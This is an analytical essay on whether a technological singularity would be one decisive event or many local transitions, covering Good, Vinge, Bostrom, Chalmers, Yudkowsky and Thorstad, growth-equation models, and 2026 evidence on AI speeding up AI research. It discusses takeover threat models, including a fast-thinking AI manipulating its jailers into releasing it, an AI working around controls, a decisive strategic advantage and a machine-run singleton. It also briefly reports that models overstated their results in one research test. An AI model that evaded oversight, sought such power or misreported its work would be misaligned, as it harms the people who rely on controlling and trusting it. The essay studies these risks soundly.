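# One technological singularity or many: single-event and piecemeal pictures, and what each implies for managing risk

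## What the singularity means, and four questions it raises

The technological singularity is a hypothesised transformation of human affairs by greater-than-human intelligence. Writers disagree on whether it is a point in time, a period, or only the limit of what people can predict. In the single-event picture, the version most people know, someone builds a machine cleverer than any human, the machine designs a cleverer one, and the world changes abruptly, everywhere and permanently. In the many-transitions picture, many partial changes arrive at different times, in different places and fields, and people can undo some of them. The choice between these pictures affects how to manage the risk, because a safeguard that suits one final event may do little for a long series of smaller ones.

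In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) counted nine meanings of "singularity" in use, from accelerating technological growth to a shift to new forms of organisation. He traced much of the confusion about the term to writers who merge things that probably occur together but don't have to.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

The term comes from a tribute to John von Neumann that his colleague, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, published in May 1958, the year after von Neumann died. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally. For example, 1/x has no value at x = 0 and grows without limit close by. Only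 one of Sandberg's nine meanings of the term involves an infinite rate of progress, and Sandberg found few writers, if any, who thought it plausible. Some critics have nonetheless dismissed the whole idea because nothing physical grows to infinity.

Ulam's report doesn't mention thinking machines. The statistician I. J. Good introduced them seven years later. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. This would set off an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers, including Sandberg and Bostrom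 (in *The Future of Humanity*), often end the quotation just before that proviso. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

Good's argument implies that machines would keep improving, but not how fast. A machine that can improve its own design might do so by a lot or a little, in an hour or in a decade. If each improvement is much harder than the one before, improvement will slow. Economists have tried to work out with growth equations whether it would speed up or slow down.

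Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, joined the two ideas and made the word famous. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored, Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge thought von Neumann had been talking about ordinary progress, whereas he considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, the world would merely get a glut of technical riches.

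Vinge described four ways such a mind might arise. A computer might "wake up", or a large network together with its users might. People and computers might become so closely linked that the pair counted as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain itself. He suspected that building up from human minds would be easier than building a new mind from nothing.

The result is now usually called superintelligence, meaning a system or community of systems that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Vinge distinguished two grades. "Weak superhumanity" is a humanlike mind that runs much faster. Vinge argued that even this would be hard to confine, because a prisoner that thinks a million times faster than its jailers has years to devise advice that would incidentally lead to its release. "Strong superhumanity" is a better kind of mind, not just a faster one. Vinge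 asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of a dog's experience.

Two claims in the paper have shaped later discussion. The first is that the transition would be faster than any earlier technical revolution. Vinge argued for this by analogy. Natural selection works at the pace of births and deaths, but humans can test ideas in their imagination and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that could run the same mental experiments far faster than humans would bring another speedup of that size. Vinge thought the triggering event might surprise even the researchers responsible, and that the "Post-Human era" would begin within a month or two, or perhaps a day or two.

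The other claim is that nobody can see past the transition. Vinge, himself a science-fiction writer, called it a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". His evidence was that writers in his field who extrapolated technology carefully could once place unimaginable changes millions of years away, but now ran into "an opaque wall across the future" quite soon. The trouble novelists have plotting such a future is only weak evidence that nobody can foresee it.

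Vinge did not treat any of this as certain. He also described a world in which hardware stops improving because nobody can automate the design work, and no superhuman intelligence ever emerges. He thought that competition between governments and firms made the singularity unstoppable if it was possible at all, but that people could still choose the initial conditions, much as a small push can determine where an avalanche starts.

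### Three claims and three senses

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to get the idea a proper hearing. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), Hanson invited 34 people to comment on it; thirteen did, Vinge replied, and two weeks of open debate on an email list followed. The most useful comment for sorting out the vocabulary was the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, which Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2000) later published with several others under the same title. Bostrom found at least three distinct things that people called the singularity:

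- Verticality: a point in time at which technological development becomes extremely fast.
- Superintelligence: the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence.
- Unpredictability: a point beyond which people can predict nothing, except perhaps what they can deduce directly from physics.

Bostrom wrote that Vinge seemed to believe all three, but that it was unclear whether all three belonged to the definition. If progress became extremely fast and superhuman AI arrived, but the future stayed partly foreseeable, one could say either that there was no singularity or that there was one and Vinge had misdescribed it. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but worth settling so that people did not talk past one another. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, later described the essential change as the development of creativity and intellect beyond those of present-day humans.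 By that wording, Superintelligence is the definition, and the other two may or may not come with it.

Technological progress could be rapid without superintelligence or a singularity. Bostrom imagined a world with mature nanotechnology, machinery that can assemble almost anything molecule by molecule, but no superintelligence. Progress there would be very fast by present standards, but Bostrom would not call it a singularity, because designing complex machines would still be extremely hard and several years would pass before most things were made with nanotechnology.

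Bostrom objected mainly to Unpredictability, the claim that people cannot know what would follow the singularity, not just that they do not know yet. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because they would have no idea what any present action would lead to. Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would spread into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, that we could use economic reasoning to predict some of the behaviour of competing agents if there were several, and that a superintelligence would have the values its makers gave it unless they made a serious mistake. The last prediction looks shaky, because many people fear exactly that mistake. But the objection to Unpredictability succeeds if even one such prediction is sound.

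Four years later the philosopher Max More, a founding figure of transhumanism (the movement for overcoming human biological limits through technology), gave a different set of three senses. They appear in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), his dialogue with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The first, the prediction horizon, is the point beyond which people can say nothing useful about the future. More noticed that this point could be a fixed date or could recede as people advance, so that they see fewer years ahead but never reach it. The second, the AI-Singularity, is a break in which superintelligent AI follows immediately on human-level AI and leaves people behind, with no guaranteed place for them. The third, the surge, which More himself expected, is a rapid but continuous passage from the human condition to a posthuman one.

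A posthuman condition is one in which lifespan, intelligence or another capacity lies far outside the present human range. Max More described it as agelessness, superintelligence and the power to reshape one's own body, intellect and emotions. *The Future of Humanity* sets a looser standard, which a society could meet through its population size, its life expectancy or its control over what people perceive, without altering human nature. Bostrom calculates in that paper that a person who kept a 20-year-old's annual risk of dying would have a life expectancy of about a thousand years.

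More's surge differs from Bostrom's Verticality. The rate of change in a surge need not come near the extreme, and More allowed that people could be at different stages of the passage at the same time. More considers the surge a singularity because it is brief by historical standards and its outcome would be largely incomprehensible to people as they are now.

Later attempts to find a common core have not resolved these differences. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, concluded that all careful accounts share acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a philosophical critique, uses an earlier formula from Eden and colleagues with three parts: some quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. Both definitions are workable, but Eden counts a change that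 takes anywhere from a few hours to decades as a discontinuity, so people who expect very different futures can all accept the formula.

The announcements of 2026 use the word just as loosely. In July Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a podcast that "we're now, like, in the singularity", which ABC News, in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), took to mean that AI could now improve itself. Shivam (2026), in *AI singularity explained*, compared this remark with Altman's essay of the year before, in which he described only a "larval version" of self-improvement, and with the view of Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that humanity stood in the "foothills". In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told economists and bankers at a meeting of the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun. In the lecture, published as *In which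 I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, Clark (2026) explained the word as AI speeding up science and technology until people struggle to keep pace, which is close to Verticality. He also quoted Vinge's line about discarding our models, but then forecast faster progress across the sciences and urged the audience to prepare, which would be pointless if Unpredictability held.

Shivam quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's objection that "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained, according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* (2026), that none of the executives making the announcement had defined the term. The dispute is partly about what machines can do and partly about what "singularity" means.

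### Four questions in one word

It helps to ask about the properties of a transition one at a time rather than whether "the" singularity will happen. Sandberg had begun to do this, noting, besides the nine meanings, that a singularity might be local, as when one system or small group races ahead, or global, as when the whole economy evolves. It might run on the timescale of computers, hardware development, human lives or history. People also disagreed on whether the important thing was its character as an event, its uniqueness or the long trend behind it. Sandberg's list omits whether anyone could reverse the change, which matters a great deal for managing risk, and adding this makes four questions.

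How many transitions are there? Eden reports that accounts differ on whether the singularity is unique or has had predecessors. There could also be several in the future. In More's view, people would fairly likely achieve very long lives before superintelligence arrived, and those would be two transitions, perhaps decades apart.

How fast is each one? The passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it is usually called takeoff. A hard takeoff lasts hours or days, and a soft one lasts years or decades. Speed is separate from date, since a takeoff could begin in three hundred years and still last only hours. *The Future of Humanity* points out that believers in the singularity usually expect it to be sudden and to come within a few decades, though neither claim logically implies the other.

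How far does the change spread? A local change stays within one place, group, field or institution, at least for a time. Descriptions of a takeoff therefore include whether one laboratory pulls ahead of the rest or many advance together.

Can anyone undo the change? A change is reversible, roughly, if something close to the earlier state can return without more sacrifice than people can bear. The word "posthuman" does not rule this out, and *The Future of Humanity* allows that a civilisation could become posthuman and later fall back to a human condition.

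Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A change can be fast but local, for example. Clark told the IMF that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did during the company's first four years. That is a drastic change in a short time, in one kind of work at one firm, whether or not similar changes follow elsewhere.

A change can also be slow but irreversible. Hunters who kill slightly more animals each year than the herd can replace will hardly notice a difference between seasons, but once the last animal dies, no later generation can bring the herd back.

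A change can also be worldwide but reversible. In the spring of 2020, most countries closed their schools within a few weeks because of the coronavirus pandemic. The schools later reopened, though pupils had lost a good deal of learning.

Each question has two possible answers, which gives sixteen combinations. The single-event picture is the combination in which there is a single transition that is fast, global and irreversible. Being one of sixteen does not make it unlikely, because the answers may be correlated in practice even though they are logically independent. For example, a superintelligence that outran every rival within a week might well reach the whole world soon afterwards, and might also prevent anyone from reversing what it had done. In that case, the speed of the transition would also make it single, global and irreversible.

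## The argument for one decisive event

The single-event picture depends on five claims, each of which builds on the ones before it:

1. AI can improve AI.
2. Each improvement makes the next one at least as easy.
3. The process runs faster than anyone outside it can respond.
4. The leader gains an advantage that nobody can contest.
5. The result is worldwide and permanent.

The writers who made this argument famous each defended part of it. Good's paragraph on the intelligence explosion covers only how machines would improve. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers turned that paragraph into a formal argument. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI-safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how much further improvement each round would produce, and how soon. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) examined how one system might use its lead to take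 control of the world.

The conclusion depends on all five claims, so it is less probable than any one of them. Someone who gave each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the whole argument about a 33% chance.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that AI will arrive before long, AI+ soon after, and AI++ soon after that. By "before long" he means within centuries, and by "soon after" he means within decades.

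One of Chalmers's arguments for the first step is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that such a simulation would be AI. Some philosophers deny that a computer could do this, or that the result would have a mind. He replies that the machine need not be a conventional computer, and that he is measuring intelligence by behaviour, so the argument doesn't require the machine to be conscious. The case for the first step now depends little on brain simulation, since companies have made most of their progress in AI by training neural networks on text and code.

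The step from AI+ to AI++ is harder to defend. It relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If so, a machine 10% more intelligent than its designers can build a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and the successor can do the same. Chalmers makes an exception for "defeaters", by which he means disasters, a lack of motivation, or deliberate prevention. He therefore concludes that superintelligence will come unless something stops people or machines from using their abilities. This conclusion falls well short of the single-event picture because it allows the steps to take decades, which would give governments a long time to stop the process.

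Yudkowsky's paper gives a reason to think they might have much less time. He illustrates it with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942. In a pile of uranium, each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to fewer than one new neutron, and grows exponentially if it leads to more than one. Fermi's pile reached an average of 1.0006 new neutrons per neutron, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later. Over those fourteen doublings, the level rose about 16,000 times.

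The team could control this only because 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fragments of the split atoms. Without the late neutrons, the average would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi understood the difference and had the control rod pulled out a few inches at a time. Someone who kept adding uranium and watching the graph might have noticed nothing alarming until it was too late.

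Yudkowsky says he isn't arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms aren't intelligent. But the example separates two questions that people often confuse: whether each round of improvement yields enough to drive the next, and how long a round takes. Building a chip factory takes years, so a process that had to wait for new factories would be slow even if each round produced large gains. An AI that could improve by rewriting its own software, or by buying or stealing time on existing computers, would not have to wait for new factories.

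Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes. In an intelligence "fizzle", every small gain in performance requires exponentially more computing power, and a million copies of von Neumann achieve little more than one. In a "combustion", AI becomes part of a world economy that is already growing exponentially, and growth speeds up gradually enough that people have some chance to react. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson. In an "explosion", a single system improves itself on existing hardware, becomes clever enough to predict protein structures, orders custom proteins by email, and uses them to build molecular machinery and far faster processors.

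Yudkowsky's main evidence for the explosion is human evolution. It did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had taken to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so gains in intelligence don't seem to have become exponentially harder. People also invented farming, science and computers but could not use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could make equivalent improvements to itself. Yudkowsky admits that this argument is very oversimplified. Even if it is right, it covers only the range from ape to human, and an engineer's next improvement may be hard in ways that natural selection's was not. Later work has also cast doubt on one detail of the scenario. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict most protein structures, even though it was a specialised program that could not improve itself or do much else.

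### What the growth equation implies

A simple equation shows what is at stake in the claim that each gain makes the next at least as easy:

dI/dt = k·I^p

Here I is the intelligence of the best AI, with today's level set at 1, and dI/dt is how fast it grows. The constant k sets the initial speed. The exponent p describes how much the present level of intelligence helps with further improvement. With k at 0.1 a year, growth starts at 10% a year whatever p is. What happens later depends entirely on p:

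| Years from now | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

The three columns come from the solutions (1 + 0.05t)², e^(0.1t) and 1/(1 − 0.05t)², where t is the number of years.

Only the last column has a fixed date because of how long each doubling takes. With p = 0.5, the first doubling takes 8.3 years and each later one takes 41% longer than the one before. With p = 1, every doubling takes 6.9 years. In both cases an infinite number of doublings would take forever. With p = 1.5, the first doubling takes 5.9 years and each later one takes 29% less time than the one before. An infinite series of times that shrink at a constant rate has a finite sum, which here is exactly 20 years. For any p above 1, the date is 1/(k(p − 1)) years away.

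Chalmers describes a similar process that he calls a speed explosion. Suppose that computer designers double the speed of computers with every two years of work, and that AIs running on those computers take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next takes six months, and computer speed becomes infinite after four years in total.

The claim that each gain makes the next at least as easy means that p is 1 or more. This condition is stricter than it sounds. Even with p = 0.5, intelligence grows by more each year than the year before, and most people would call that acceleration. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad points out that growth can accelerate in absolute terms without accelerating in percentage terms. He also shows that k matters. At 2% a year, exponential growth would take almost 350 years to multiply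 intelligence by a thousand, while doubling every two years would take twenty. So people who agree about p can still disagree about whether anyone would have time to respond.

No physical process could follow the last column to the end, because an infinite amount of anything would need infinite energy. Long before that, some effect too small to notice at the start would become large enough to limit growth. For example, suppose we subtract a drag of 0.001·I² from the right-hand side of the equation. At the start this slows growth by only 1%, but when I reaches 10,000 the drag cancels the growth term and I stops increasing.

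In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted an explosive growth curve to world population and found that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population had grown very fast, from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but then growth slowed, and the date has now passed with a little over eight billion people alive. Thorstad uses the case to warn against extending such curves in models such as one in Bostrom's book, where intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18.

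But the argument for a decisive event doesn't depend on infinite growth. In the example with drag, growth stops at 10,000 times today's level, which would be enough for such an event. Chalmers likewise argues that physics limits intelligence, but that the human brain is unlikely to be anywhere near the limit. The argument depends on how far the process goes before p drops below 1.

### Whether each gain makes the next one harder

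In the 1998 discussion of Vinge's paper, Hanson objected that designers make the easy improvements first, so the later ones take more work. Thorstad has since developed this into the most thorough case against an intelligence explosion. He grants that machines might approach human intelligence and disputes only that they would then keep accelerating.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks: the easiest discoveries are made first, and each new one takes more work. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (in constant money) produced more than forty approved drugs, but in the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. In chip-making, research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and companies kept up the usual pace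 only by spending vastly more on research. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same problem, because even better researchers can't replenish the supply of easy discoveries.

That is a good reason to expect research to get harder, but an explosion could still happen. Suppose the growth rate of I is proportional to R^λ·I^(−β), where R is research effort, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AIs do all the research, then R rises in step with I, and the growth equation has an exponent of p = 1 + λ − β. As long as λ is larger than β, p stays above 1 even if ideas get steadily harder to find. Thorstad acknowledges that several models of explosive growth already allow for falling research productivity.

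His own example of chips can also support the opposite view. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the research effort needed to keep up that pace rose only eighteenfold. In the equation, this makes λ about five times β. If every doubling of the transistor count had also doubled the research effort, progress would have accelerated sharply. Drugs and crops look much worse for the argument, and nobody knows which of these fields AI research will resemble as the easy discoveries run out.

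Thorstad's answer to the point about chips is that transistors aren't intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. If intelligence behaves like that, λ is small and the process fizzles.

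This is probably the strongest of Thorstad's objections, though it depends heavily on the choice of scale. In the Elo system, which rates chess and Go players, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. If a player gains 400 points every decade, their rating grows linearly while their odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence. Thorstad asks for a measure relevant to intelligence that grows exponentially, and researchers have begun to offer some, with mixed results.

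Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck can limit the speed of a whole process. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit and leave the rest unchanged, the whole can become at most ten times faster. AI research requires ideas, chips, electricity, data and time for experiments, and he finds it implausible that all of them would become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

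The usual reply is that much of the progress may not need new hardware. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth examined the possibility of a software explosion, in which AIs improve AI software so effectively that progress sustains itself on a fixed stock of chips. That would avoid the wait for factories, but researchers also use chips to test ideas, so a fixed stock limits the number of experiments. Better software would have to make up for the shortage, for instance by letting AIs run each experiment with less computation or choose more informative ones.

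Thorstad's remaining argument is about the burden of proof. He considers sustained explosive growth so unusual that it needs exceptionally good evidence, and he finds that its defenders offer very little. Chalmers, for instance, supports the proportionality thesis by arguing that a relatively small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average human was enough for Turing to design a computer while the average human produced nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, and that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. He is right that the example can't show that returns stay high over many generations of machines. But refuting a bad argument for p above 1 leaves p unknown, and what has happened inside AI companies since he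 wrote is better evidence about it than the Turing example.

### Evidence from AI research itself

AI can already do some of the work of improving AI. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model, Luna, on its own from fairly vague instructions. Post-training is the later stage of training, in which developers turn a raw model into a useful one. An intelligence explosion would need an AI that could design its own successor without human help, which people in the field call full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic said in June 2026 that nobody had achieved this.

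The best evidence on how much AI speeds up the work comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and interviewed about 15 of its staff. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The evidence METR could publish comes mainly from an index of many benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

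METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's speed-up. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, but described that figure as very uncertain. If the causes simply add together, Anthropic without AI's help would have been moving about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Anthropic's staff gave far higher numbers. In informal polls reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR gave this very little weight, because people had answered without much thought and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same amount. A bottleneck would produce about the gap seen between 12 and 2. If AI made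 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest alone, the overall pace would double.

Code output can be misleading in the same way. Thomas Kwa of METR has argued that an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic's researchers produce does not necessarily mean close to eight times as much research, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

METR's estimate also has weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, on which AI may improve fastest, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) printed in full a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who defended the redactions on the grounds that the details were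 commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

A doubled pace could come from an explosion or from a one-time improvement, such as models becoming good enough at programming to take over a large share of it. The date of the next doubling should help more in telling these apart than the size of the present one. In the growth equation, whenever p is above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps doubling, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. With p = 1.5, it doubles after 10 years, again after 5 more, and again after another 2.5. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, but it was not confident, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as new data came in.

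Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested whether AI can supply the judgement to choose good experiments, which is scarcer than code. The AI being tested proposed experiments but did no programming. A second AI carried them out, and the first then decided what to try next. The eight tasks came from AI research, such as selecting training data, and each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip. The researchers gave 24 human experts the same AI assistant and computing limit, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

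The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half as much computing to get equally far. An average run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. Since December 2025 the efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months, compared with every fourteen months before that. Thorstad asked for this kind of measure, and it is directly relevant to the software explosion because better choices of experiment can partly make up for a fixed supply of chips.

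Jaffe and Sherburn also measured the quality of the final results, regardless of how much computing they took. Quality had doubled every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. At those rates, efficiency doubles almost five times for each doubling in quality, a pattern similar to the one Thorstad found in chess and weather forecasting. The tasks were easy to check and gave quick feedback, and someone else had already chosen the problems. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their efficiency trend into an existing forecasting model, the AI Futures Model, the probability that better research judgement alone would set off a singularity rose from 51% to 88%. They called the substitution naive, and the probability would presumably be lower if the trend in final results were the relevant one.

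AI did much worse when researchers asked it to invent something new. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models had to find a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The models also overstated their results.

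AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* went further and left agents to work for six days on the main questions of two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote the originals reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had some ideas that impressed the reviewers but dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data, and they finished with more than half of their budget unspent. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and two papers are a very small sample. But the agents failed at the things the other tests leave out, such as giving up on a bad direction and trying another.

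These results support the claim that AI can improve AI, as long as people still choose the problems. They also give some support to the claim that each gain makes the next at least as easy, but only for about a year of progress and on tasks that are easy to check. Forecasters who have seen much the same evidence still disagree widely. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who told the IMF that the singularity had begun, has moved his expected date for full recursive self-improvement from 2028 to 2027, partly because of TasteVal. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in November 2026 that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. In a debate Patel published later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Although he took the more sceptical side, Erdil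 also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

### From a faster laboratory to control of the world

Even if AI research accelerated without limit, that alone would not give anyone control of the world. Proponents of a single decisive event must also show that the leader's advantage would be overwhelming, that nobody else could respond in time, and that the leader's control would last.

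Yudkowsky points out that a uranium pile doesn't try to push out a control rod, whereas an AI with its own goals might try to get around any control in its way, so people would need to do more than respond quickly. Secrecy would also make it harder to respond. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an early 2026 essay from Hyperdimensional, predicted that the automation of AI research would happen almost entirely behind closed doors. METR's findings fit this. It estimated a speed-up of about 1.7 times using public models alone, and the estimate rose to 1.9 only when it included models that Anthropic had not released.

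So far, though, outsiders have been able to keep up. METR published its report a week after it finished its work. During the eleven weeks METR spent at Anthropic, the company would have made about as much progress as it made in five months at the old pace. That is difficult for a regulator, but far slower than an overnight takeover. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, opposed it. These people knew what was happening and disagreed about what to do. The Hyperdimensional essay also argues that the automation is unlikely to arrive as one recognisable event, and that in an important sense it has already begun.

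Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. He thought that whether a project gained such a lead depended largely on the speed of takeoff. If the passage to superintelligence took only days, the leading project would probably finish before any rival had properly started, whereas if it took decades, rivals would have plenty of time to catch up or copy it.

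Under the growth equation, an ordinary lead becomes enormous only if growth is explosive and lasts long enough. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* estimated in spring 2026 that American AI models were about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, thanks to roughly ten times as much computing power. Suppose two rivals follow the same curve seven months apart, with k at 0.1 as before. If p = 1, the leader is always 6% more intelligent than its rival. If p = 0.5, the gap is about 4% after ten years and shrinks from there. If p = 1.5, the gap is 12% after ten years, but after 19 years the leader is two and a half times as intelligent as its rival, and about five weeks before the explosion date it is 47 times as intelligent, although it is still only seven months ahead.

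That calculation also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader, but rivals hire each other's staff, read each other's papers, and study each other's products. McCandlish's worry that METR's evidence would help other developers shows that at least one leading company thinks its methods are worth copying. A leader could try to prevent this by keeping its best models to itself, as Anthropic did for a time with the ones METR examined, but it would then earn nothing from selling them. Sandberg has also set out conditions a single system would have to meet to dominate everyone else, and economic friction would make them harder to meet.

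Superior intelligence also doesn't guarantee power. A system 47 times as intelligent as its rival, on whatever scale, would still need factories, weapons, money or human helpers to act on the world, and its rivals might own most of these. Yudkowsky tries to fill this gap with his story of proteins by email, which involves a technology so powerful that very little else would matter. Data on how fast Anthropic's benchmark scores rise can't settle whether such a technology exists, because that is a question about physics and engineering.

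The last claim, that the outcome would be worldwide and permanent, relies on the idea of a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage could create one by disarming its rivals and preventing new ones from arising. There are fairly strong reasons to expect a singleton run by a machine to last. Human rulers die, and their successors often have different goals. A machine could copy its goals exactly into its successors and watch for threats to those goals, so people would have only one chance to get them right.

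This part of the argument also has gaps, because the leader might not use its advantage. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not try to conquer the world with them. Bostrom considered that example and suggested that an AI might lack the restraints on human governments, such as internal disagreement and an aversion to large gambles. That is plausible for some designs and unknown for most. A singleton also need not be permanent. A democratic world government would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, and if it kept holding elections, people could vote to undo what it had done.

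## The argument for many local transitions

Someone can expect machines to surpass humans at everything and still doubt that the world will change all at once. Several people took this position in the 1998 symposium that Hanson organised on Vinge's paper. The comments by Brin and colleagues contain early versions of most of the arguments for many partial transitions, and later writers have mainly added evidence.

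### Resistance to runaway growth

Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, claimed in the opening comment that most of humanity would not take part, because "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". He meant a drag on growth from ordinary trouble such as glitches and power failures. He also expected that any small group that raced ahead would still have to protect its physical necessities from an envious majority.

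The growth equation shows what such a term can do. Take the case that explodes after 20 years (p = 1.5), with a drag ten times as strong as before:

dI/dt = 0.1·I^1.5 − 0.01·I²

The drag now cancels a tenth of the growth at the start, and growth stops at I = 100.

| Years from now | No drag | Drag of 0.01·I² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4 | 3.1 |
| 15 | 16 | 7.3 |
| 20 | infinite | 23 |
| 25 | – | 67 |
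| 30 | – | 96 |

In the right-hand column, growth starts at 9% a year, peaks at 25% a year when I reaches 25, and then falls. The growth rate rises for the first twenty years, as it would in an explosion, so people living through those years could not tell from the trend alone that growth would level off.

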